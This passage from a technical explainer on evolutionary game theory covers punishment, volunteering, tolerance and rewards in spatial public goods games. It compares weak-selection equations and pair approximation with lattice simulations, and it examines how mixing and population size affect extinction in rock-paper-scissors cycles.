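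In a well-mixed population, a rare punisher loses 0.4 on its contribution and spends 2.8 on punishing four free-riders in each game. Because most free-riders never meet it, the punisher earns 3.2 less than they do however large the fine is, so the all-free-rider state is always stable.

On the graph, the relevant comparison is between the punisher and a free-rider next to it. Over five games, the punisher loses 2 on its contributions. Three of its 20 co-players are punishers, so it pays to punish the other 17, at a cost of 11.9. The free-rider has three punishers among its co-players and pays 3β. Punishers therefore spread from rarity if 3β is greater than 13.9, or β greater than 4.63. The general threshold is

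β* = [(k + 1)/3][c − rc/(k + 1) + kα] − α.

Below this threshold, punishers can still spread if they start out common enough. In a population without contributors, the dividing line is an unstable equilibrium. With random mixing, free-riders make up

x_D = [rc/(k + 1) − c + kβ] / [k(α + β)]

of the population at this equilibrium. On the graph, they make up

x_D = [(k + 1)(rc/(k + 1) − c + kβ) − 3(α + β)] / [(k − 2)(k + 3)(α + β)].

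With a fine of 5, the first formula gives 19.6/22.8, or 0.86, so punishers take over a well-mixed population if they start above 14 per cent. A higher fine moves the equilibrium closer to 1, but it never reaches 1. The second formula gives 80.9/79.8, or 1.01. A share cannot exceed 1, so this equilibrium does not exist on the graph, and punishers spread from any positive share.

### Second-order free-riding

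Contributors are second-order free-riders under peer punishment too. In a well-mixed population, they earn 4αx_D more per game than peer punishers, so punishers decline relative to them whenever free-riders are present. If punishers become too rare, free-riding becomes advantageous again.

On the graph, the benefit of punishment goes mainly to those who live near punishers. If x_E is the share of punishers, a free-rider next to a punisher has 3 + 14x_E punishers among its 20 co-players. A free-rider next to a contributor has only 14x_E. With random mixing, both would have 20x_E. Punishers therefore compete against neighbours who pay more fines than the contributors' neighbours do. Subtracting the two growth rates shows that the ratio of punishers to contributors grows at a rate proportional to

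x_D(3β − 11.9).

Above a fine of 3.97, punishers gain on contributors for as long as any free-riders remain.

*Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó, 2011) describes a similar effect under strong selection. Contributors and punishers form separate territories, and each group competes with the free-riders on its own. Punishers do better against the free-riders, so they displace the contributors without competing with them directly.

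Once the free-riders are gone, contributors and peer punishers earn the same, and every mixture of the two is a resting state. The final mixture depends on where the population started. It can keep out new free-riders only if it includes enough punishers. With a fine of 5, the minimum share of punishers is 2.4 per cent on the graph and 2.0 per cent in a well-mixed population. With a fine of 0.7, the minimums are 20 and 14 per cent.

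In a finite population, chance gradually changes this mixture. Wang and colleagues add that a steady trickle of new free-riders may eventually eliminate the contributors. By their equation, this happens in the example only if the fine is above 3.97. With a lower fine, each new free-rider lowers the punishers' payoff more than the contributors', so the trickle slowly weakens the population's defence against free-riding.

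### Pool punishment

A pool punisher pays a fixed 0.7 per game, and its presence triggers the full fine. Next to a rare punisher, a free-rider pays the fine in two of its five games, the one it hosts and the one the punisher hosts. Other punishers near the first one add nothing, because the free-rider meets them in a game where it already pays. The punisher loses 5 × (0.4 + 0.7) = 5.5 over its five games. It therefore does better than the free-rider if 2β is greater than 5.5, or β greater than 2.75. For other values,

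β* = [(k + 1)/2][c − rc/(k + 1) + α].

Random mixing again leaves the all-free-rider state stable against any fine.

Above the threshold, contributors, free-riders and punishers on the graph beat one another in a cycle. Contributors and punishers do not form a lasting mixture, because pool punishers lose payoff even when there is nobody to punish. Contributors therefore displace punishers when free-riders are rare. Free-riders then displace contributors, since r is less than 5, and once free-riders are common, punishers can spread again. In a well-mixed population, punishers cannot spread once free-riders are common, so the population stays at free-riding.

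Wang and colleagues list only equilibria with at most two strategies, but their equation also has one with all three. With a fine of 5, this equilibrium is unstable and consists of about 60 per cent contributors, 37 per cent free-riders and 3 per cent punishers. Near the edges of the triangle, the population instead approaches a heteroclinic cycle, in which each lap eventually takes about four times as long as the one before. A finite population would probably lose a strategy unless mutation brought it back. The network thus lets pool punishment repeatedly interrupt free-riding, whereas strong peer punishment can end it.

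### Mild fines work less well

A network helps punishers only if the fine is high enough. The table shows the share of punishers above which they defeat free-riders in a population without contributors:

| Fine | Peer, well-mixed | Peer, graph | Pool, well-mixed | Pool, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 57% | 60% | impossible | impossible |
| 1.2 | 42% | 39% | 46% | 58% |
| 2 | 30% | 21% | 18% | 10% |
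| 5 | 14% | any share | 6% | any share |

For peer punishment, the graph is better for punishers than random mixing once the fine exceeds 0.9. A free-rider next to a punisher has 3 + 14x_E punishing co-players on the graph and 20x_E with random mixing, so it faces more punishers on the graph only while punishers are a minority. A smaller fine works only if punishers are the majority, and clustering then reduces the number of punishers a free-rider faces. Clustering also exposes each punisher to more free-riders, and punishing them lowers its payoff. At a fine of 0.9, the share of punishers needed for punishment to succeed is exactly one half in both settings.

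For pool punishment, the change comes at a fine of 1.47. Below a certain fine, punishers cannot defeat free-riders, whatever their starting share. The network raises this minimum fine from 0.10 to 0.24 for peer punishment, but only from 1.10 to 1.11 for pool punishment.

The pool-punishment example with a fine of 1.2 shows the effect when contributors are also present. At shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, free-riders temporarily lose share in a well-mixed population, but on the graph their share rises slightly from the start. A free-rider next to a contributor pays the fine in 2.0 of its five games on average, compared with 3.0 under random mixing, so the punishers' presence gives contributors much less of an advantage. Free-riders next to punishers pay in 3.3 games, but this does not offset what the punishers spend.

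### Comparison with strong selection

All these thresholds assume that payoffs barely influence copying. Wang and colleagues compare them with earlier simulations of the same games in which payoffs strongly influence copying. The simulations used a square lattice with four neighbours per player, the Fermi rule and δ = 2. At that selection strength, a neighbour whose total payoff is higher by 1 has an 88 per cent chance of being copied, and a single fine can change a player's payoff by more than 1.

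The two methods give broadly similar results as fines rise. Free-riders win when fines are low. When fines are high and punishers give up little to impose them, peer punishment eliminates free-riders and pool punishment produces a cycle. In between, Wang and colleagues predict that the outcome of peer punishment depends on the starting shares. The simulations also have a region where either free-riders or punishers can take over, depending on chance and population size.

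With r = 2 and a punishment cost of 0.8, the weak-selection equation implies that peer punishers are certain to defeat free-riders only above a fine of 5.53, but in the simulations of Szolnoki and colleagues, free-riders died out above 2.10. The simulations also included pool punishers, who soon disappeared. One likely reason for the lower threshold is that punishers on a large lattice do not have to spread from isolated individuals, because a random starting arrangement contains some colonies of punishers, and a large enough colony can expand along its border.

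When only these two strategies are present, such a border stays still at a fine of about 1.00. This is close to the fine of 1.1 at which the weak-selection equation has its unstable equilibrium at half punishers and half free-riders. The equation may therefore predict which strategy wins at a border better than it predicts whether a few scattered punishers can spread.

In the simulations, all three strategies coexist at fines between 1.48 and 2.10, which the weak-selection equation does not predict. Punishers and free-riders both lose heavily where their territories meet, so contributors spread in a thin layer along the border. Free-riders advance where contributors become numerous, because nobody there punishes them, but punishers push them back elsewhere.

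This mechanism needs strong selection. Wang and colleagues explain that under weak selection, payoffs do not affect the shape of the clusters, although clusters still affect payoffs. The comparison also changes the network, so the differences in the numbers cannot all be attributed to selection strength. The square lattice has no triangles, but it has many loops of four players, which pair approximation ignores.

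Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc (2011), in *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment*, found the cycle under pool punishment at much lower fines than the equation predicts. With r = 2 and a cost of 0.1, the cycle was the most stable outcome at a fine of 0.79, compared with a weak-selection threshold of 1.75. At a cost of 0.01, they also found ranges of fines in which punishers coexist with free-riders or take over completely. The equation allows neither outcome when contributors are present at the start, because contributors always spread among pool punishers. In the simulations, free-riders can eliminate the contributors first, and copying alone cannot bring them back.

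Both approaches show, surprisingly, that raising the fine can make punishers rarer. Szolnoki and colleagues found this effect within the cyclic regime. A higher fine hurts free-riders, which helps the contributors they exploit, and contributors in turn displace punishers. The interior equilibrium of the weak-selection equation changes in the same direction. With r = 3 and a cost of 0.7, raising the fine from 3 to 5 lowers the punishers' share at that equilibrium from 5 to 3 per cent and doubles the contributors' share from 30 to 60 per cent.

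## What do simulations on lattices and random networks show when payoffs matter strongly?

When selection is strong, an equation for the strategy shares alone is not enough on a network, so researchers simulate each player. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation* (2002), Szabó and Hauert simulated one game on two networks and compared the results with a well-mixed population.

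### One game in three settings

The game is a prisoner's dilemma with loners. Two contributors earn 1 each, and two free-riders earn nothing. When a free-rider meets a contributor, the free-rider earns b, which lies between 1 and 2, and the contributor earns nothing. If either player is a loner, both receive a fixed payoff σ, here 0.3. Players add up their payoffs from all their neighbours and copy by the Fermi rule with noise K = 0.1. This corresponds to a selection strength of δ = 1/K = 10, so a player has a 95 per cent chance of copying a neighbour whose total is only 0.3 higher.

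In a well-mixed population, only loners remain, whatever the value of b. If x is the share of contributors, free-riders earn (b − 1)x more than contributors, so the ratio of contributors to free-riders always falls. Once contributors make up less than σ/b of the participants, which is 20 per cent for b = 1.5, loners earn more than free-riders. Participants then decline and do not recover. The voluntary public goods game also ends with only loners when r is 2 or less.

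On a square lattice with four neighbours per player, loners die out if b is below 1.0262, because they spread by displacing free-riders and there are too few free-riders to sustain them. Above 1.0262, all three strategies coexist. Each place on the lattice passes from contributors to free-riders to loners and back to contributors, but distant places do so at different times, so the overall shares stay nearly constant.

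The third setting is a random regular graph, where each player also has four neighbours, but they are drawn at random from the whole population. All three strategies coexist at steady shares when b is between 1.0386 and 1.485. Above 1.485 the shares follow a limit cycle, with swings that grow as b rises. Above about 1.82 the swings become so large that a strategy dies out, and the population ends up with a single type. At b = 1.8, close to this point, about 87 per cent of runs with a million players ended with only loners and 13 per cent with only free-riders.

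| | Square lattice | Random regular graph | Pair approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loners survive above b = | 1.0262 | 1.0386 | 1.0485 |
| Shares oscillate above b = | never | 1.485 | 1.467 |
| A strategy dies out above b = | never | about 1.82 | about 1.85 |

The lattice doesn't oscillate, probably because its regions are too far apart to synchronize. The most distant players on Szabó and Hauert's 600 by 600 lattice are 600 steps apart, whereas on a random network of half a million players with four neighbours each, about a dozen steps are enough to reach nearly everyone.

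The weak-selection equation of Ohtsuki and Nowak reproduces some of these results. For four neighbours and pairwise comparison, it has a stable equilibrium with all three strategies at every b between 1 and 2. At b = 1.5 it consists of 14 per cent contributors, 43 per cent free-riders and 43 per cent loners. The equation also implies that a greater temptation to free-ride leads to fewer free-riders and more loners, as happens in the simulations on both networks. Free-riders who do better against contributors reduce the number of contributors, who are the ones that displace loners. But the equation can't produce the limit cycle on the random network, because it is a replicator equation with a corrected payoff table, and such equations have no limit cycles for pairwise games with three strategies.

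### Which network pair approximation describes

Pair approximation can also be used when selection is strong, but its equations for the pairs have to be solved numerically. The probability that a player copies a neighbour depends on the strategies of both players and of the six others they play against. Pair approximation estimates the probability of each arrangement of these strategies from pairs alone, so the number of neighbours is the only property of the network it uses. Each player has four neighbours on both the lattice and the random graph, so the equations are identical.

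They describe the random graph much better. All three thresholds in the table are within 2 per cent of the simulated ones, and the predicted swings in the free-riders' share are also close. On a large random graph, the six outer players are seldom linked to one another, as the approximation assumes. On a square lattice, four of the six form two neighbouring pairs, which closes two loops of four players. These loops make the strategies of the outer players more alike than the approximation allows.

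### Higher average payoffs without growth

Szabó and Hauert found that on both networks, contributors earn clearly more on average than free-riders, and the population as a whole earns more than the loners' income. The gain is smaller on the random graph, where contributors form clusters less easily. In the well-mixed voluntary public goods game, no type earns more than the loners in the long run.

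Under the replicator equation, contributors would become more common relative to free-riders when their average payoff is higher. On the lattice, the shares hardly change. A contributor in the middle of a cluster earns the maximum payoff, but all its neighbours are already contributors, so it has no one to convert. Only players at a border can change the shares, and their payoffs may be very different from the average. The average payoff of each strategy in a structured population therefore doesn't show which one is spreading.

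### Public goods on a lattice

In *Phase Transitions and Volunteering in Spatial Public Goods Games*, Szabó and Hauert (2002) simulated groups of five on a square lattice. Each player's payoff comes from one game with its four neighbours, not from all five games it could join. The noise level is again 0.1, and a small switching cost makes players slightly less likely to change strategy.

Without loners, contributors survive on the lattice if r > 4.526, a threshold less than a tenth below the r > 5 they need with random mixing. This small advantage depends on strong selection, since the threshold stays at 5 under weak selection and pairwise comparison.

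Pair approximation puts the threshold at 2.694, far too low. Szabó and Hauert attribute the error to correlations among more than two players. Just above the true threshold, contributors live in isolated colonies that wander, merge and split, and a colony's survival depends on its shape. At r = 4, for example, a contributor earns 0.6 more than a free-rider with one fewer contributing neighbour, but 0.2 less than a free-rider with the same number. Contributors therefore have the advantage along a smooth border but may lose it along a ragged one. Pair frequencies contain little information about the shape of a colony's border.

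Adding loners with an income of σ = 1 extends the range in which contributors survive:

| Value of r | What remains on the lattice |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | Loners |
| 2 to 4.6005 | All three strategies |
| Above 4.6005 | Contributors and free-riders |

Below r = 2, even a group of only contributors earns less than the loners. This threshold is 1 + σ, where σ is the loners' income, so σ = 0.5 would lower it to 1.5. The well-mixed game also has a threshold at r = 2 for an equilibrium with all three strategies, but that threshold comes from the return on a contribution in a group of two and does not depend on σ.

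In the middle range, travelling waves cross the lattice as free-riders invade areas held by contributors, loners replace the free-riders, and contributors then replace the loners. Without loners, free-riders would take over the whole lattice in nearly all of this range. The exception is the narrow strip from 4.526 to 4.6005, where contributors could survive without loners, but free-riders are still common enough to support some loners. Pair approximation is very inaccurate for the compulsory game but predicts the shares of the three strategies fairly well in this range, possibly because contributors no longer have to survive in isolated colonies surrounded by free-riders.

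### How strategies disappear

A phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's behaviour at a threshold. Many transitions fall into a few classes, and those in the same class follow the same mathematical laws near the threshold, even if the systems have little else in common. The extinctions of contributors at 4.526 and of loners at 4.6005 both belong to the directed percolation class, which describes things that spread from neighbour to neighbour and can die out, such as infections.

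Szabó and Hauert found that the share of contributors in the compulsory game is proportional to (r − 4.526)^0.55 near the threshold. For loners the exponent is 0.58. Halving the distance to the threshold therefore reduces the share by only about a third, and most of the decline takes place very close to the threshold. Under pair approximation, the share would be proportional to the distance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the share of loners also follows directed percolation on the square lattice, but on the random graph it falls in proportion to the distance.

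The transition at r = 2 is different. As r approaches 2 from above, free-riders become rare, contributors and loners become equally common, and the patches of each grow in inverse proportion to r − 2. The fluctuations in their shares grow roughly as (r − 2)^(−1.72). Szabó and Hauert point out that this resembles the Ising model, the standard model of a magnet near the temperature where it loses its magnetism.

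The large patches make simulations in this region unreliable unless the lattice is very big. Szabó and Hauert used lattices of up to 2,000 by 2,000 players. On a small lattice, the few free-riders can easily die out by chance, after which contributors displace the loners and take over. Someone who ran only small simulations might wrongly conclude that volunteering leads to full cooperation.

### When a lattice reduces cooperation

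In 1992 Nowak and May showed that contributors can survive on a lattice in a prisoner's dilemma where they would die out in a well-mixed population. All players in their model update at once, and each adopts the strategy of the highest scorer in its neighbourhood. The paper prompted many simulations, from which Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, conclude that a lattice reliably promotes cooperation in this game, although they had found in 2004 that it usually reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game.

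Suppose getting home is worth b = 3 to each driver in the snowdrift game, and shovelling costs c = 2, split if both shovel. Two shovellers then earn 2 each, a lone shoveller earns 1, a driver who lets the other shovel earns 3, and two idle drivers earn nothing. The table compares this game with the prisoner's dilemma above at b = 1.2, for a player with four neighbours. Shovellers count as contributors.

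| Contributing neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: contributor earns | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: free-rider earns | 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Snowdrift: contributor earns | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Snowdrift: free-rider earns | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

A single contributor in the prisoner's dilemma soon disappears, because it earns nothing while the free-riders next to it earn 1.2 each. In a block of contributors, each one along a straight edge has three contributing neighbours and earns 3, while the free-rider opposite earns 1.2, so the block expands. At corners and in notches, free-riders can have the advantage, since one that touches three contributors earns 3.6. The surviving contributors are therefore mostly in large, compact clusters.

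In the snowdrift game, a single contributor earns 4 and its free-riding neighbours earn 3, so contributing spreads without needing a cluster. But a free-rider in the gap between two branches of contributors earns 6, more than the 5 earned by a contributor at the tip of a branch. The gaps therefore tend to stay open, and the contributors form thin, branching filaments. These filaments have a long border for their size, which exposes contributors to many free-riders.

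A well-mixed population playing this version of the snowdrift game settles at 50 per cent contributors. For pairwise comparison, Ohtsuki and Nowak's weak-selection equation gives the same figure on a network, because its correction is zero when b/c is 3/2. The equation predicts more contributors than random mixing at lower costs and fewer at higher costs. Doebeli and Hauert report that, under strong selection, the lattice has fewer contributors than a well-mixed population at all but very low costs. When costs are high enough, contributors die out on the lattice, although they would persist in a well-mixed population. Pair approximation also predicts this decline.

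Spatial structure also gives contributors only limited help in the prisoner's dilemma. According to Hauert (2006), in *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, contributors in the donation game on a lattice generally survive only if the net benefit of mutual help is at least ten times its cost, so b/c must be at least about 11. Contributors still do better here than under weak selection with pairwise comparison, where no value of b/c would save them, but worse than under weak selection with death-birth updating, where they spread if b/c is above 4.

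### Groups that are more mixed than random

Hauert simulated both kinds of dilemma with groups of five. Each player has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones, and plays with four of them chosen at random. Each contribution is worth w times the one before, so returns diminish when w is below 1. With w = 0, only the first contribution has value.

The first three rows of the following table are snowdrift-type games with costs chosen so that a well-mixed population would have 50 per cent contributors. In the last row, contributors would die out under random mixing. The lattice results are for players who copy a better-scoring neighbour with a probability proportional to the payoff difference:

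| w | Well-mixed | Lattice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | about a third |
| 0.5 | 50% | about 50% |
| 0.8 | 50% | nearly all, with patches of free-riders |
| 0.9, higher cost | 0% | about a third |

Hauert also counted how many contributors each group contained, which tests the multinomial formula directly. In the last game, most groups consisted almost entirely of contributors or almost entirely of free-riders. With w = 0, groups were more evenly mixed than random draws from the same population would be, because filaments place contributors and free-riders side by side.

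The replicator equation can predict the shares of strategies correctly even when the population is not well-mixed. In the game with w = 0.5, the share of contributors is what the equation predicts, but uniform groups are much more common than under random sampling. With diminishing returns, the gains and losses from this clustering happen to balance.

### Updating rules and noise

How much a lattice harms cooperation in snowdrift games depends heavily on how players update. When Hauert replaced proportional copying with birth-death or death-birth updating, contributors rose well above 50 per cent in all three snowdrift-type games in the table, including the one with w = 0. In the other snowdrift-type games he simulated, the lattice still harmed cooperation in some games under birth-death updating, but in almost none under death-birth updating. In the fourth game, contributors made up about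 a third of the population under proportional copying, 18 per cent under birth-death updating and 90 per cent under death-birth updating.

Under weak selection, too, death-birth updating is better for contributors than birth-death updating. The threshold for survival depends less on the rule. In groups of five with constant returns, Hauert found that contributors need r above roughly 2.5 to survive under any of the three rules. Szabó and Hauert's threshold of 4.526 is also for groups of five on a square lattice, but their players have four neighbours instead of eight and follow a different copying rule. A threshold for a lattice therefore means little without details such as the number of neighbours and the copying rule.

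The timing of updates can also matter. Hauert (2004), in *Cooperation in structured populations*, considers players who contribute with some probability instead of always or never. In the snowdrift game, a lattice lowers this probability if everyone updates simultaneously but raises it if players update one at a time. Perc and colleagues warn that simultaneous updating can produce spurious results, especially when players always copy the better strategy. The symmetrical, carpet-like patterns that Nowak and May's rule can generate depend on this combination.

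Noise affects pairwise and group games differently. In the pairwise prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice, contributors withstand the greatest temptation to defect when the noise level K is intermediate. On lattices where triangles of neighbours overlap, they do best when K is close to zero. Perc and colleagues report that in public goods games a K close to zero is best for contributors on every lattice they compare, with or without triangles. Players who are not neighbours still meet in the same groups, which has much the same effect as adding links between them.

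Doebeli and Hauert mention simulations of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma in which contributors survive over a wider range of payoffs on random regular graphs than on lattices. They call this surprising because compact clusters are harder to form on random graphs.

### Tolerance, rewards and promises

Models with more strategies often behave quite differently on a lattice than in a well-mixed population. Szolnoki and Chen (2015), in *Benefits of tolerance in public goods games*, add a fourth type to contributors, free-riders and loners. These tolerant players contribute if the number of free-riders in their group is below a limit, and otherwise stay out. Monitoring lowers their payoff in either case. Szolnoki and Chen average the payoffs with the multinomial formula and solve the replicator equations for the well-mixed population. They then simulate up to 41 million players on the lattice,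 each taking part in five five-player games.

If tolerant players leave as soon as there is one free-rider, they die out in the well-mixed population, however low the cost of monitoring. On the lattice, they can replace loners in the cycle with contributors and free-riders. With a limit of two free-riders, tolerant players can survive in both settings, sometimes with only free-riders alongside them. In the well-mixed population, this raises the average payoff above the loners' income.

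The starting shares can determine which mixture of strategies survives in the well-mixed population, but not on a sufficiently large lattice that starts with all four types in random positions. On such a lattice, each possible mixture forms somewhere, and the one that can invade the others eventually spreads everywhere.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Offer of a reward does not always promote trust in spatial games*, study investors who entrust one unit to a trustee. The unit triples, and the trustee either returns a fixed fraction or keeps everything. Investors may also pay for a reward that only trustworthy trustees receive. In a well-mixed population, trust collapses with or without this option. Rewarders always earn less than plain investors by the cost of the reward, so the ratio of rewarders to plain investors shrinks exponentially. If trustworthy trustees return 60 per cent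 and the reward is worth 2, they earn more than untrustworthy ones only while rewarders make up more than 90 per cent of all investors. A reward of 6 lowers this threshold to 30 per cent, but the rewarders' share eventually falls below that too.

On a lattice of 300 by 300 players with strong selection, trust can survive. When trustees return 60 per cent and rewarding costs 0.1, a reward of 2 leads every investor to reward. Raising the reward to 6 reduces the share of trustworthy trustees to about 63 per cent, and with still larger rewards some investors stop investing. Larger rewards keep trustees honest even where only some investors pay for them, so plain investors, who invest without rewarding, can displace the rewarders. Trustees next to these plain investors then stop returning money. Plain investors are second-order free-riders, like contributors who leave punishment to others. Cheaper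 rewards can also reduce trust. When trustees return half, every investor rewards at costs fairly close to the maximum of 0.5.

*Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (Song, Ogbo and colleagues, 2026) models a donation game in which players can first announce that they will contribute. The announcement is free and not binding. Each of the eight strategies specifies whether to announce, whether to contribute if the partner announces, and whether to contribute if the partner is silent. All of them carry a reasoning cost except "announce and always contribute" and "stay silent and never contribute".

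In a finite well-mixed population, free-riders take over as selection becomes stronger, even if reasoning costs nothing. On a lattice with δ = 10, contributions remain common up to a benefit-to-cost ratio as low as about 4.3, provided that reasoning is cheap enough. Up to seven strategies coexist. At a high benefit-to-cost ratio and a moderate reasoning cost, four of them displace one another in a cycle:

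- Players who announce, and contribute only if their partner also announces, invade silent free-riders.
- Unconditional contributors displace these conditional players because they save the reasoning cost.
- "Suspicious" players, who stay silent and contribute only with silent partners, exploit the unconditional contributors.
- Silent free-riders exploit the suspicious players.

An earlier version of the model had only four strategies and left out the suspicious players, who contribute only with people who have promised nothing. Its region of high cooperation on the lattice was much smaller. The effect of a network can therefore depend on whether the modeller includes a particular strategy, even one that looks unpromising.

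## How much mixing do the equations need, and what do experiments show?

A network changes the outcome of a game mainly by making neighbours more alike than strangers. Under weak selection, when each individual has k neighbours, the likeness u between neighbours settles at 1/(k − 1), so the random-mixing equations become accurate when everyone has enough neighbours. They also become accurate when individuals change partners or move around too fast for this likeness to build up.

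### How many neighbours are enough

With 11 neighbours per player, u is 0.1, and with 101 it is 0.01. How small u needs to be depends on the game and the updating rule. In the hawk-dove game with V = 4 and C = 6, two thirds of a well-mixed population are hawks at equilibrium. According to the equation of Ohtsuki and Nowak, the share of hawks on a network is within one percentage point of that figure if each player has at least 36 neighbours under pairwise comparison, or at least 101 under death-birth updating.

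In the donation game with death-birth updating, the well-mixed equations are a good approximation only when each individual has many neighbours compared with the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c. No fixed number of neighbours is therefore enough for every benefit. A contributor has about one more contributing neighbour than the free-rider it competes with, however many neighbours each has. As a result, help that costs 1 and is worth 200 spreads in a large population where everyone has 100 neighbours, although it would die out under random mixing.

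### How fast partners have to change

Suppose that each link breaks at a rate of w per unit of time and a link to a random member of the population replaces it, so that everyone still has k neighbours. Each player copies a neighbour once per unit of time on average. The likeness between two neighbours, Ann and Ben, changes whenever either of them copies somebody, and a new partner in Ben's place starts with a likeness of zero. With the assumptions of pair approximation, u settles where

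2[1/k + ((k − 1)/k)u² − u] = wu.

Under death-birth updating, a contributor has (k − 1)u more contributing neighbours than a competing free-rider, so contributors spread if b(k − 1)u is greater than kc. For four neighbours this gives:

| Rate at which links break (w) | Likeness (u) | b/c needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 32 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 272 |

If links change about as often as strategies, the network loses only part of its effect. If links change ten times as often as strategies, contributors need a larger benefit than most real interactions provide, and the well-mixed equation is a good guide for ordinary values of b/c.

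On a network, players usually copy the same people they play with. Under weak selection and pairwise comparison, the replicator equation still holds, up to a change in speed, if only one of these two groups is redrawn at random. If players meet random strangers but copy fixed neighbours, all users of a strategy have the same average payoff as in a well-mixed population. Clustering then only reduces the number of neighbours who use different strategies, which multiplies the speed of the dynamics by (k − 2)/(k − 1), where k is the number of neighbours each player has. If players instead meet fixed neighbours but copy random strangers, each copied strategy appears at a random place in the network, so clusters don't form.

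Changing partners restores random mixing only if the new partners are chosen at random. In Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2010), *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Dynamical Networks*, individuals either imitate a partner or adjust their social ties, so the network changes along with the strategies. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that contributions stayed high when people could change their links often and collapsed when links changed only rarely. Frequent changes kept contributions high because people dropped free-riders and sought out contributors, and this selectivity made the population less like a well-mixed one.

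Partial mixing can also have effects that neither extreme has. *Deterministic extinction by mixing in cyclically competing species* (2016) examines types that live on a ring and beat one another cyclically, with some mixing across the whole ring. At a finite rate of mixing, types can go extinct even without chance fluctuations, although the well-mixed equations predict that they coexist. A partially mixed population therefore may not behave like an average of a network and a well-mixed population.

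### Mixing and population size

Population size and mixing affect the equation's accuracy in different ways. Mixing determines whether the equation uses the right average payoffs, and if it does, size determines how closely the actual shares follow the equation. Bacteria growing on a plate can form a huge population that is badly mixed. The groups of 14 students in the experiment of Semmann and colleagues were small but well mixed, because a computer drew the players at random for each round.

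The difference matters most for closed orbits, where selection does not correct chance deviations as it does near a stable equilibrium.

Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006), in *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, worked out how long such a cycle lasts. Their population has N individuals of types A, B and C. When an A meets a B, the B becomes an A. Likewise, B converts C, and C converts A. In an infinite population, the shares a, b and c follow the zero-sum rock-paper-scissors equations, and the product abc stays constant.

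In a finite population, the average product falls. When an A takes over a B, a rises by 1/N and b falls by 1/N, so the product changes by

c(b − a)/N − c/N².

If time runs so that this happens Nab times per unit, it contributes abc(b − a) − abc/N to the average rate of change. The other two kinds of encounter contribute the same expression with the letters rotated. The terms with b − a, c − b and a − c cancel, which leaves

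−3abc/N.

The average product therefore falls to 5 per cent of its initial value after N units of time. A product of zero means that a type has died out. One of the two remaining types beats the other, so soon only one is left.

Starting from equal shares, Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that the first extinction takes 0.62N units of time on average. A lap near the equal mixture takes about 11 units and larger laps take longer, so a population of 1,000 completes at most about 57 laps by the mean extinction time. The probability that extinction has happened by time t depends only on t/N. It is about 4 per cent at t = N/10, 48 per cent at t = N/2 and 83 per cent at t = N. Simulations with 100, 200 and 500 individuals fall on the same curve. For this game, the limit theorems about large populations therefore mean in practice that the equation is reliable for times much shorter than N.

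Dobrinevski and Frey (2010), in *Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models*, compare this with the other kinds of cycle:

| Path under the equation | Average time to extinction grows as |
|---|---|
| Spiral into an equilibrium | e^N |
| Closed orbits | N |
| Spiral out to the edge | log N |

An outward spiral amplifies small deviations exponentially, so a larger population does not prolong it much. Increasing the population from 100 to 10,000 makes closed orbits last about 100 times as long, but an outward spiral only about twice as long.

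In a cycle of four types, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, while A and C don't interact, and neither do B and D. The equations again produce closed orbits, and the waiting time is again proportional to N. But this time one of the two non-interacting pairs eventually dies out by chance, and the members of the other pair can then coexist indefinitely.

Extinction is slower when individuals interact in larger groups. In *Coevolutionary dynamics of a variant of the cyclic Lotka-Volterra model* (2019), each encounter involves three individuals, two of one type and one of another. The extinction probability still depends on t/N, but it is lower at every time than with pairwise encounters. The voluntary public goods game also has closed orbits, so the time until it loses a strategy should grow as a power of N rather than exponentially.

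### Mobility on a lattice

Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games*, put three such types on a square lattice. Each site is empty or holds one individual of type A, B or C. A can kill a neighbouring B, B can kill a neighbouring C, and C can kill a neighbouring A, leaving the victim's site empty. Any individual can reproduce into a neighbouring empty site. Killing and reproduction both occur at rate 1. At rate ε, neighbours swap places or an individual moves to a neighbouring empty site.

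Without spatial structure, the population would spiral outwards towards a heteroclinic cycle until two of the types died out by chance. On the lattice, when individuals move little, all three types persist and form rotating spiral waves.

The result depends on mobility, M = 2ε/N, which is proportional to the area that an individual explores per unit of time, with the whole lattice as the unit of area. Reichenbach and colleagues ran between 500 and 2,000 simulations per setting, on lattices from 20 by 20 to 200 by 200, and counted how often two types had died out after N units of time. The larger the lattice, the more abruptly this probability rose from zero to one as mobility increased. They put the threshold at

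M = (4.5 ± 0.5) × 10^(−4).

An individual at the threshold explores less than 0.05% of the lattice per unit of time, so a population can lose its diversity long before everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. This happens because the width of the spirals grows with the square root of mobility. At the threshold the spirals outgrow the lattice, leaving no room for regions at different stages of the cycle.

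Because M includes the size of the lattice, a larger habitat needs a higher rate of swapping. The necessary rate is about 9 per unit of time on a 200 by 200 lattice and about 225 on a 1,000 by 1,000 lattice. A larger population in a larger habitat is therefore harder to mix, although once well mixed it follows the equations more closely than a smaller one.

The numerical threshold applies when killing and reproduction occur at equal rates, and it changes if the rates differ. Reichenbach and colleagues argue that a threshold should exist whenever individuals move and the well-mixed cycle spirals outwards. For the bacterium *E. coli* on a 10-centimetre plate, with about ten generations a day, they estimate the threshold at 500 square micrometres per second. *E. coli* can explore more than 1,000 square micrometres per second in very soft agar and less in firmer agar, so an experimenter could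 test the prediction by varying the agar's firmness.

### Bacteria on plates and in flasks

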